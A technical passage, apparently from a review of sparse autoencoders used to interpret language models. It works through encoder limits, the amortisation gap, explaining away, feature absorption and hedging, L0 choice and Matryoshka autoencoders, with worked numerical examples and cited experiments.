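Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices. Four manifolds were active on each input. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and different values of k. When k was small, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and when it was large, many redundant latents were active. With k between about 8 and 16, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the true manifolds.

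Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. None achieved compact capture. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions, which they interpret as dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

The example of years also suggests that a sensible code can have both positive and negative couplings. A latent for years ending in 7 should have a positive coupling with one for the 1980s, since the two together encode 1987, and a negative coupling with one for years ending in 3.

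The team compared measures of dependence on nine latents, the three best each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-firing (the probability that one latent is active given that another is) separated the three groups most clearly. Overlap and the correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test is small, and it does not show that the Ising model improves on the much simpler conditional probability.

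The full procedure also found groups without labels. In a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this recovery unreliable, because many latents respond to several parts of a manifold or to more than one concept.

Couplings also cannot fully distinguish latents that represent one manifold from latents for different concepts that often appear together, although Bhalla and colleagues introduce them for this purpose. Conditioning on other latents removes a dependence only if those latents account for it. The latents for Paris and France, for example, would keep a positive coupling if no other latent explained why they appear together. The artificial data did not test this, because the manifolds active on each input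 were chosen at random, with no tendency for particular ones to appear together.

A coupling of zero implies that two latents are independent given the others if every pattern of activity has a positive probability. TopK does not meet this condition, since patterns with more or fewer than k active latents never occur. The model also leaves out how strongly each latent is active, so it would treat "many of" and "almost all of" alike if both phrases activate the same two latents.

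Firing statistics also don't show whether latents act independently inside the network. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested this by steering, or changing a latent's strength and observing the effect. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept when judged by correlation, but steering it generally affected many concepts, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the training data.

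## Can a one-pass encoder represent correlations between latents?

An encoder can use a correlation between two latents only if evidence for one affects the output of the other. In a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, each latent's output depends only on one weighted sum of the entries of the input x. Each sum measures x's projection onto one direction, so this type of encoder is a single-projection encoder. The sum can include evidence about other features, which is enough to handle some correlations and overlaps exactly.

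### What one weighted sum can do

Take two atoms in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their overlap is 0.6. If the first latent's encoder row equals its atom, its score on x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ is z₁ + 0.6z₂, so the second feature at strength 2 adds 1.2 of cross-talk. The row w₁ = (1, −0.75) removes all of it:

w₁·d₁ = 1

w₁·d₂ = 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0

The score now equals z₁ for any value of z₂. Similarly, the row (0, 1.25) gives the second latent a score of z₂ for any value of z₁. A ReLU encoder with these two rows recovers both strengths exactly, whether the features fire independently, always together or never together.

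The row w₁ amounts to inhibition with fixed weights, because the score it gives equals

1.5625(d₁·x) − 0.9375(d₂·x)

The more x resembles the second atom, the more the encoder subtracts from the first latent's score.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call d₁ the feature's representation vector and w₁ its probe vector. In their example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each feature's probe is perpendicular to the other's representation vector, so both features can be read off perfectly. In general, a feature's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors themselves can overlap strongly. A sparse autoencoder's encoder rows and atoms can therefore differ without either being wrong.

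Cancelling cross-talk makes the encoder more sensitive to noise. For two atoms with overlap c, the cancelling row has length 1/√(1 − c²) and amplifies noise in x by the same factor, which is 1.25 at an overlap of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.9. One row can also cancel only a limited number of features. A row with d entries can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, and a network in superposition has more features than that.

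### A feature between two others

Adding a third atom, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), is enough to reach this limit in the plane. The row (1, −0.75) still gives the second feature a score of 0, but it gives the third a score of 1.2 per unit of strength, more than the first feature gets. The row (1, 0.75) gives the second feature 1.2 and the third 0. The row (1, 0) gives both 0.6.

A threshold cannot solve the problem, because the first direction lies between the other two:

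½(t d₂ + t d₃) = 0.6t d₁

The weighted sum at a midpoint is the average of the sums at the two ends. If the latent is off for the input t d₂ and for the input t d₃, both sums are at or below the threshold, and so is their average. The latent is therefore also off at the midpoint of the two inputs, which is the first feature at strength 0.6t. This holds for every positive t, so a latent that stays off for the second feature and for the third at every strength never turns on for the first.

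The argument holds only if strengths vary widely. If all strengths lie between 1 and 1.6, the row (1, 0) gives the first feature at least 1 and the others at most 0.96, so a threshold of 0.98 separates them. No row and threshold can do this once the largest strength is more than about 1.67 times the smallest.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, for closed and bounded sets, a single ReLU latent can separate a concept's inputs from the rest only if the convex hulls of the two sets share no points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains the set and every straight line segment between two points in the region.

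Several latents together can identify a feature that none of them represents alone. In the example, the latents with rows (1, −0.75) and (1, 0.75) are both active on the first feature, but only one of them is active on the second or third. The code therefore identifies the first feature when both latents are active.

Zhang and colleagues found such combinations in autoencoders trained on a Gemma language model. They took 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as chance and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both fired. For 31% of the pairs, the description picked out these tokens well (an F1 above 0.7). In one pair, one latent fired on forms of "add" and its translations, and the other on verbs of arranging and sorting. They fired together on verbs for adding, inserting and removing, a shared meaning that someone interpreting the latents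 one at a time would miss.

TopK gets the three-direction example right with one latent per feature. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature at strength t | t | 0.6t | 0.6t |
| Second feature at strength t | 0.6t | t | −0.28t |
| Third feature at strength t | 0.6t | −0.28t | t |

With k = 1, TopK keeps the right latent at the right strength in every row of the table, however large or small t is. It can do this because latent 1 is on only if two weighted sums, (d₁ − d₂)·x and (d₁ − d₃)·x, are both positive. A single weighted sum could not replace them.

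### The amortisation-gap theorem

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a one-pass encoder must fail on some inputs even when a search could recover every code. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. There are more features than dimensions (m > d).
2. Up to k features can be active at once, in any combination, and k is at least 2.
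3. The dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property.

The third condition ensures that the correct code is unique. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if multiplying by D nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. Suppose this holds for codes with up to 2k active entries. Two different codes with k active entries each differ in at most 2k places, so D cannot map their difference to zero, and the two codes produce different activation vectors. The three atoms in the plane fail this test for k = 2, since d₂ + d₃ = 1.2d₁. Five atoms in four dimensions give unique codes for k = 2 if any four of them are linearly independent.

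The proof considers the scores on inputs that contain a single feature. Let Pᵢⱼ be latent j's score when only feature i is present, at strength 1. For now, the encoder has no biases. The m × m matrix of these scores is

P = DᵀW_encᵀ

The scores are computed from x, which has only d entries, so P has rank at most d. Suppose the encoder still recovers every code correctly.

If only feature i is active, latent i has to output 1, so Pᵢᵢ = 1. Every other latent j has to output 0, so its score Pᵢⱼ must be zero or negative.

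Now suppose features i and j are both active at strength 1. Their contributions to latent j's score sum to 1 + Pᵢⱼ. Latent j has to output 1, so Pᵢⱼ must be zero.

The same holds for every pair, so P is the identity matrix. Its rank is m, which is more than d. This is a contradiction, so the encoder must get some code wrong.

The argument depends on pairs of features being active together. If only one feature is ever active, negative scores cause no error, because ReLU sets them to zero. This is why ReLU could handle the three directions 120 degrees apart one at a time, although their matrix of scores has rank 2. The gap can also be small if features are rarely active together. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions and each is active with probability p. A ReLU readout then has an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for storing only one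 of the features. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01.

Adding biases to the encoder does not remove this limitation. When feature j is on, latent j has to output 1 whether or not feature i is also on, so Pᵢⱼ is again zero. When only feature i is on, latent j's score is therefore its bias, which cannot be positive because the latent has to be off. The diagonal entries of P must then be at least 1, so the rank is still m. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, adding biases made no statistically significant difference to the autoencoders.

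O'Neill and colleagues' proof is for ReLU, but much the same argument applies to the strengths that TopK outputs. TopK compares scores to choose which latents to keep, but the strength it outputs for each one is that latent's own score, including any cross-talk. In the three-direction example, an input with the first two features at strength 1 gives scores of 1.6, 1.6 and 0.32. TopK with k = 2 keeps the right latents but gives both a strength of 1.6 instead of 1.

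### Why encoders can still work on most inputs

O'Neill and colleagues explain why the theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that a one-layer autoencoder can recover sparse codes, including those by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019). The earlier results assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution. Under these assumptions, the encoder finds the active features with high probability, or recovers their strengths approximately. The theorem rules out only exact recovery of every allowed code, and it does not establish how large the errors are or how often they occur.

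Garg and colleagues measure how demanding it is to handle every input. They allow each strength an error of up to ε and ask how many dimensions a network needs if one weighted sum per feature has to succeed on every code with k active features. The answer lies between constant multiples of

(k² / ln k) · ln(m/k) and k² ln m

where the constants depend on ε. A search for the sparse code needs only about k ln(m/k) dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. Ignoring the constants, a search needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to each weighted sum does not substantially change the requirement.

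The factor k² comes from the worst case, in which the cross-talk from all k active features has the same sign. On a typical input, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to derive a bound for random directions and any fixed set of k active features with strengths of at most 1. Without noise, every dot product is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

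d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

With a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, 20 active features require about 3,060 dimensions and 100 require about 15,300. An error below 0.5 lets a threshold distinguish a feature at strength 1 from an absent one. The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k, as it does for a search. The theorem is therefore compatible with encoders that select the right latents on most inputs.

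Vompa's bound is less reassuring when features are correlated, because it assumes that the directions are independent of which features are active. If two features usually fire together and their directions overlap, their cross-talk is systematic, so it does not average out. Training can produce rows that cancel the most common cross-talk. In the three-direction example, (1, −0.75) works very well as the first latent's row if the third feature almost never occurs. But when the third feature does occur, the first latent fires at 1.2 times that feature's strength.

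An encoder can thus fit the combinations in its training data and fail on new ones. In Vompa's example, a readout that benefits from the usual overlap between "Christmas" and "December" loses that benefit on "Christmas in July". Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise expect a small amortisation gap on familiar combinations and a larger one on new ones, although they found in their experiments that the learned dictionary is the main bottleneck.

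### Explaining away

So far, the inputs contained no noise, so the correct code was certain. With noise, an encoder has to weigh possible explanations of the input, and evidence for one explanation can make another less likely even if the features are independent. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this effect, called explaining away, with a standard example from statistics. A wet lawn could be caused by rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, because rain already explains the wet lawn.

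In the numerical version, x consists of two measurements, the wetness of the lawn and the wetness of the roof. Rain adds (2, 3) to x and the sprinkler adds (2, 0), so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.55. Rain and the sprinkler each occur with probability 0.1, independently of each other. Each measurement also contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.05.

Each combination of causes has a weight, which is its prior probability times exp(−r²/2.205), where r is the distance between x and the wetness that the combination predicts. For a lawn wetness of 2 and a roof wetness of 3, the weights are 0.0900 for rain alone, 0.0015 for the sprinkler alone, 0.0016 for both and 0.0022 for neither. The sprinkler's probability is the weight of the two combinations that include it divided by the total weight, (0.0015 + 0.0016)/0.0954, or about 0.03. The same calculation for other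 measurements gives the following probabilities.

| Lawn wetness | Cause | Roof 0 | Roof 1.5 | Roof 3 | Roof 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rain | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Sprinkler | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Rain | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Sprinkler | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The sprinkler does not wet the roof, but a wetter roof makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. Once rain is practically certain, a wetter roof has no further effect. With a lawn wetness of 4, the probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 0.95 to 0.41 as roof wetness rises from 0 to 3, and then stays at 0.41.

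In effect, the threshold for the sprinkler depends on whether it is raining. If it is certainly not raining, the sprinkler is more likely than not to be on once the lawn wetness exceeds 2.21. If it is certainly raining, rain already accounts for 2 units, so the threshold is 4.21. A JumpReLU latent whose only input is the lawn wetness must use the same threshold in both cases.

A latent can do better by also using the roof measurement. The row (1, −2/3) is perpendicular to the rain direction (2, 3), so it cancels rain exactly. With a threshold of 2.21, it gives the right lawn cutoff for a dry roof and for a roof wetness of 3. But it subtracts two-thirds of the roof measurement, including its noise. If it is raining and noise raises the roof wetness to 4.5, the lawn cutoff rises to 5.21, when it should stay at 4.21. The right correction is to subtract only the rain's contribution to the lawn,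 which is 2 if it is raining and 0 if it is not.

Vafaii and colleagues numerically fitted the best single-projection encoder for this example, allowing any weights and any function of the weighted sum. Its row for the sprinkler was proportional to (1, −0.36), a compromise between ignoring the roof and cancelling rain completely. At a lawn wetness of 2, it gave the sprinkler a probability of 0.14 when the roof wetness was 1.5 (the correct value is 0.29) and 0.06 when the roof wetness was 3 (the correct value is 0.03).

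### Why no function of one projection is enough

Proposition 4.1 of Vafaii and colleagues shows that better fitting could not have removed these errors. It assumes that each feature is on or off independently of the others, with any prior probability strictly between 0 and 1. The activation vector is the sum of the active atoms plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each entry. If a latent's atom overlaps with another atom without being parallel to it, then no row w, bias b and function f satisfy

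f(w·x + b) = p(zᵢ = 1 | x) for every x

The proposition holds for a function f of any shape, so it is stronger than the argument about thresholds. In the three-direction example, the row (0, 1) gives 0 for the first feature and a non-zero value for each of the others. A function that is positive only at exactly 0 would distinguish the first feature at every strength, although it would also be positive on an empty input. By the proposition, even a function like this cannot compute the exact probability.

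The idea of the proof is to ask in which direction x has to move to change the probability fastest. For a function of w·x, the answer is always along w, because moving perpendicular to w changes nothing. For the true probability, the direction depends on the input. With two features, the log-odds of the first, L(x) = ln[p/(1 − p)], has the gradient

∇L(x) = d₁ − c(x)d₂

where

c(x) = p(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 0, x) − p(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 1, x)

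The number c(x) measures how much less likely the second feature would be if the first were present. It is close to zero when the input makes clear whether the second feature is present, and the gradient then points along d₁. If the second feature is uncertain and the atoms have a positive overlap, c(x) is larger and the gradient turns away from d₂. A single w cannot point in all these directions, so no function of one weighted sum can equal the probability.

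The exceptions follow from the same formula. If the atoms are perpendicular, c(x) is always zero. If they are parallel, subtracting a multiple of d₂ does not change the gradient's direction. The full proof extends the argument to any number of atoms. For almost every dictionary with at least two atoms and at least two dimensions, no latent is an exception.

In the rain example, the gradient for the sprinkler turns a long way. If it is clear whether it is raining, c(x) is zero and only the lawn matters. If rain is as doubtful as possible, c(x) is 0.72 and the gradient is proportional to

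(2, 0) − 0.72 × (2, 3) = (0.56, −2.16)

The roof then matters almost four times as much as the lawn for deciding whether the sprinkler was on.

The example also shows how the proposition goes beyond the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues. It has only two features in two dimensions, so without noise a pair of cancelling rows would recover both exactly. The limitation comes from overlap and uncertainty together, and it appears even without superposition in the sense of more features than dimensions.

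Vafaii and colleagues also show that if the atoms are not too long relative to the noise, a single-projection encoder cannot come arbitrarily close to the right probabilities. Even the best such encoder is worse, by a fixed amount on average, than the best approximation that assigns each latent its own probability and treats the latents as independent. For atoms of equal length, it is enough that the length is less than two standard deviations of the noise.

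In the rain example, the average divergence from the exact probabilities is 0.0216 nats for the fitted encoder and 0.0085 for the better approximation. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) The difference is small in absolute terms. Its size in language models depends on the overlap and noise in those models, which the theory does not determine.

### Which encoders the result covers

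The proposition applies to any latent whose output depends on one weighted sum. It therefore covers latents in ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in the usual gated autoencoders, whose two paths share their directions. It also covers BatchTopK latents once a fixed threshold has replaced the ranking. During training, a BatchTopK latent competes mostly with latents on other inputs, so replacing the ranking removes little explaining away.

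This argument does not cover a gated autoencoder whose two paths use separate directions, because each latent then depends on two weighted sums. The weights in both sums are still fixed in advance. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this version performed slightly worse than the one with shared directions.

TopK is not covered either, since whether a latent is on depends on the scores of all the others. But this dependence does not guarantee the right probabilities. Suppose the encoder's rows are the rain and sprinkler directions, scaled to length one. If the lawn wetness is 2 and the roof wetness is 3, the scores are 3.6 for rain and 2 for the sprinkler. With k = 1, TopK correctly keeps rain and turns the sprinkler off. If both are on and the measurements are 4 and 3, the scores are 4.7 and 4, and TopK still turns the sprinkler off, which is now wrong. With k = 2, TopK keeps both latents,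 which is right in the second case but wrong in the first.

The proposition does not carry over directly to transcoders, whose atoms make up the output of an MLP block instead of x.

### What this means for correlated latents

A single-projection encoder can produce correlated outputs. Evidence for one feature can also raise or lower another latent's score, but only by a fixed weight that cannot depend on the rest of the input.

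A fixed weight can even make a latent more likely to fire when a feature that often occurs with its own is present. Suppose the atoms for Paris and France are perpendicular and the France latent has a threshold of 0.5. If its encoder row is the France atom plus 0.1 times the Paris atom, its score is the strength of France plus a tenth of the strength of Paris. France at strength 0.4 is too weak to activate the latent alone, but Paris at strength 2 raises the score to 0.6, so the latent fires. However, the usual loss doesn't reward the encoder for learning such a row.

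The boost is also the same in every context. In a text about Paris, Texas, the name "Paris" is not evidence for France, so a Texas feature should cancel the boost. A negative weight on Texas would do this, but it would also lower the France score in a text about a Texan company that exports to France, where there is no boost to cancel. The correction should apply only when Paris and Texas are both present, but a weighted sum has no term for that combination.

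An encoder that outputs one probability per latent cannot represent some kinds of dependence between latents, even if every probability is exactly right. With a lawn wetness of 2 and a roof wetness of 1.5, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 0.29. If they were independent, both would be on with a probability of 0.085. The true probability is 0.005, because either one is enough to explain the wet lawn. A model would have to represent the probability that both are on to express that the two are alternatives.

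## What do correlated features do to the learned dictionary?

The atoms were fixed in the examples so far, but in practice a sparse autoencoder learns its atoms and encoder together. If features are correlated, atoms that mix several features can have a lower loss than the true atoms, and often a better encoder would not change this.

### Absorption

Suppose a child feature appears only with its parent, as "dog" appears only with "mammal". Their directions, c and p, are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The possible inputs are then zero, p and p + c.

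A dictionary with the atoms p and c needs two latents, each of strength 1, to rebuild p + c. If the second atom is (p + c)/√2 instead of c, a single latent of strength √2 rebuilds p + c just as well. This lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the sum of the strengths from 2 to about 1.41.

For this to work, the parent latent has to be on for p and off for p + c. The encoder row p − c achieves this:

(p − c)·p = 1

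(p − c)·(p + c) = 0

Researchers call this absorption. The child latent now includes the parent's direction, and the parent latent does not fire when the child is present. The encoder row p − c uses the same fixed-weight inhibition that cancels cross-talk between overlapping atoms. In this case the true features do not overlap, and the fault arises because the encoder can make one latent depend on evidence for another.

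A perfect encoder would not prevent absorption. Given the atoms p and (p + c)/√2, a search for the sparsest code of p + c also uses only the merged atom. Absorption occurs because training rewards sparsity, and the merged dictionary can represent p + c with one active latent instead of two.

*A is for Absorption* proves that the loss falls steadily as the dictionary approaches this solution. In the proof, the parent latent has the encoder row p − δc and the child latent has the atom c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the strengths on p + c add up to 2 − δ. This sum overstates the decrease because the child's atom becomes longer than 1. Weighting each strength by the length of its atom gives (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

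The team also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK autoencoder, where merging two features into one latent leaves room for another active latent. A separate test showed absorption without a strict hierarchy. The child feature appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise. When both were present, the parent latent stayed active, but its strength fell from 1 to 0.67.

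### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption in a real language model because the first letter of every word is known. *A is for Absorption* used prompts that ask Gemma-2-2B for a word's first letter and recorded the activation vectors at the word itself. For each letter, it trained a linear probe, a supervised classifier that uses one weighted sum of the activations. It then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 release of autoencoders for Gemma 2, for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe.

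In a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", though a probe for the same feature classified that word correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the usual amount of the "starts with S" direction.

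To check whether the language model uses this contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from its atom before zeroing the latent, so this latent was supplying the first-letter information.

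The team counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, every main latent for the letter was off, and one other latent that contained some of the probe's direction had a much larger effect than the rest. By this measure, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. It occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including those with an L1 penalty and those with TopK. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes words for which several latents share the parent's direction or a main latent still fires weakly.

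A feature can also split harmlessly. One dictionary had separate latents for lower-case and upper-case L, which are easy to find and combine. An absorbed feature is harder to notice because someone looking at the strongest examples of latent 6510 would have no reason to suspect that "short" is missing.

### When the children disappear instead

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an L0 penalty favours the opposite outcome, in which one parent latent replaces the latents of its children. In its model, child i has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent direction shared by all the children, rᵢ is a perpendicular direction specific to child i, and α sets how much the children differ. The table compares the loss for different ways to encode an input with k active children, with values for α² = 0.25 and k = 2.

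| Code | Active latents | Squared error | Cost at λ = 0.3 | Cost at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | k | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Parent latent only | 1 | α²k | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Parent latent plus one for each child's specific part | k + 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The parent latent alone is cheaper than one latent per child if λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

which is 0.5 in this example. The last row of the table is the code that keeps parent and children apart, and it always costs λ more than one latent per child. In the cheaper code, every child's atom contains the parent direction, which is absorption in the earlier sense. In this model, the L0 penalty therefore only decides which level of the hierarchy loses its own latents.

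The formula matched a numerical comparison of the two codes in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, but this mainly checks the algebra. In a harder test, trained TopK autoencoders switched from one code to the other near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all involved families of 16 children.

The evidence from a language model is more indirect. In autoencoders for Pythia-160m, the team compared how well the atoms matched the direction of a word family, such as fruit, with how well they matched its members. The differences followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11 on families not used to develop the measure. The team had adopted this measure after finding that their preregistered one depended mostly on family size.

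### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If the dictionary has too few latents, correlated features cause a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. A latent for one feature then also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

The simplest case is a dictionary with a single atom. Suppose the parent appears alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%. If there is no offset, the average squared error of a unit-length atom d is

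E‖x‖² − E(d·x)² = 0.5 − E(d·x)²

The atom p gives an error of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The best atom is proportional to p + 0.30c and gives an error of about 0.07. This atom slightly misrepresents the parent when the parent appears alone, but it reconstructs part of the child when both are present. These errors assume the best possible strength for each input, so even a perfect encoder would not remove hedging.

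Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features to test how correlation affects the mixture. When the features fired independently, the latent represented the more common one correctly, and the offset b included 0.2 of the other, which fired on 20% of inputs. When the second feature was a child of the first, the latent included about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature.

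The offset explains these signs because it supplies the average strength of the feature that has no latent. If that feature is positively correlated with the latent's own feature, it is stronger than average when the latent is on, so adding some of its direction to the atom reduces the error. If the correlation is negative, the feature is weaker than average when the latent is on, so subtracting some of its direction reduces the error.

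A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging when the positive correlation was weak enough, because mixing the second feature into the encoder row also makes the latent fire when that feature appears alone, which increases the penalty. The penalty did not help when the correlation was negative, or in a strict hierarchy, where the second feature never appears without the first. With two latents instead of one, the autoencoder learned both features correctly as long as neither implied the other.

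Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If the old atoms had included parts of the features that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts. They measured how much the old atoms changed along the new ones, relative to an autoencoder with the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the change expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2b, the result was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher at 4,096 and below.

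They also followed one new latent, which fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of its direction belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This fits the explanation, but nobody knows the language model's true features, so the test cannot show how far any atom is from the right one.

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. Changing the width therefore exchanges one fault for the other.

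### The wrong L0

Features can also lack a latent because the autoencoder allows too few latents to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features that each fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

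They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The atoms of the other four features each gained a positive component of the common feature but no component of one another. When the correlations were −0.4, the added component was negative, and when there was no correlation, the atoms stayed correct. In a language model, the atom for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature only because the two subjects rarely appear together.

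A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true features at the same L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if only one latent may be active and two features ever appear together, the true dictionary for those two features does not minimise the error. A small change towards mixed atoms already reduces the error. The proof assumes that the encoder selects the latent that leaves the smallest error and gives it the best strength, so the result holds even for a perfect encoder. It also assumes no offset, which is probably why co-occurrence is enough in the proof, while in the experiments the features had to be correlated.

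An L0 that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. With an L0 of 18 in the experiment with 50 features, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. When L0 is too high, the true dictionary can reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so a wrong dictionary can match its reconstruction loss but not improve on it.

The true L0 is unknown for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for mixing using the average absolute overlap between all pairs of atoms, which can be computed without it. Atoms that share components of the same features overlap more, and on the artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents to detect known concepts also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many published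 autoencoders have an L0 under 100, which would be too low by this standard.

An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range above 200, so it could rule out low values but not identify the best one. A single best value may not exist, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. In the first-letter experiments on the same model, individual latents detected letters best at lower values, with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters.

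The width of the dictionary also matters. With 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was near 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the atoms still mixed some features because of hedging.

### How much co-firing a recovery guarantee allows

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) train sparse autoencoders by adjusting each latent's bias until the latent fires on a chosen share of inputs. They prove that a simplified version of this method, with fixed biases, finds every true feature with high probability under several conditions. These include random feature directions, similar feature frequencies, only a few features per input, and enough latents in the autoencoder.

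One condition on co-firing is that, for any two features, the share of inputs containing one that also contain the other must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In an experiment with 256 features, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as co-firing approached 1/√n, which is 6.25% in this case.

Language models almost certainly violate the condition. With a million features, the limit on overlap would be 0.1%, but a child feature shares all of its inputs with its parent feature. Even independent features can exceed the limit, because a feature present on 10% of all inputs is also present on about 10% of any other feature's inputs.

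The limit applies only to this proof and this method, and recovery can still succeed beyond it. In the 50-feature experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, 1/√n is about 14% and the most common feature fired on 34.5% of inputs, yet BatchTopK learned every feature when L0 was right. Those features were perpendicular, however, which makes the task easier.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main remedy for absorption changes the loss and keeps the ordinary encoder. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several group sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full dictionary. The first m₁ latents have to rebuild the input on their own, and so do the first m₂, and so on:

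loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. The method is named after Russian dolls because the groups are nested.

Suppose the parent's latent is in the smallest group and the child's is not. On the input p + c, the smallest group's squared error is 1 if the parent's latent is on, since only c is missing, and 2 if it is off. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it adds 1 to the loss of every group that contains the parent's latent but not the child's.

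On artificial data whose features form a tree, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed parent features into their children, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption and less overlap between atoms, but slightly worse reconstruction. It also takes somewhat longer to train because it computes additional reconstructions.

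*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises SAEBench results in which Matryoshka autoencoders also did well on practical tests. They were usually at or near the top at detecting concepts, removing a chosen concept and removing spurious correlations. Their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. Bussmann and colleagues found that other designs often got worse as it grew, which fits the observation that absorption increases with dictionary size.

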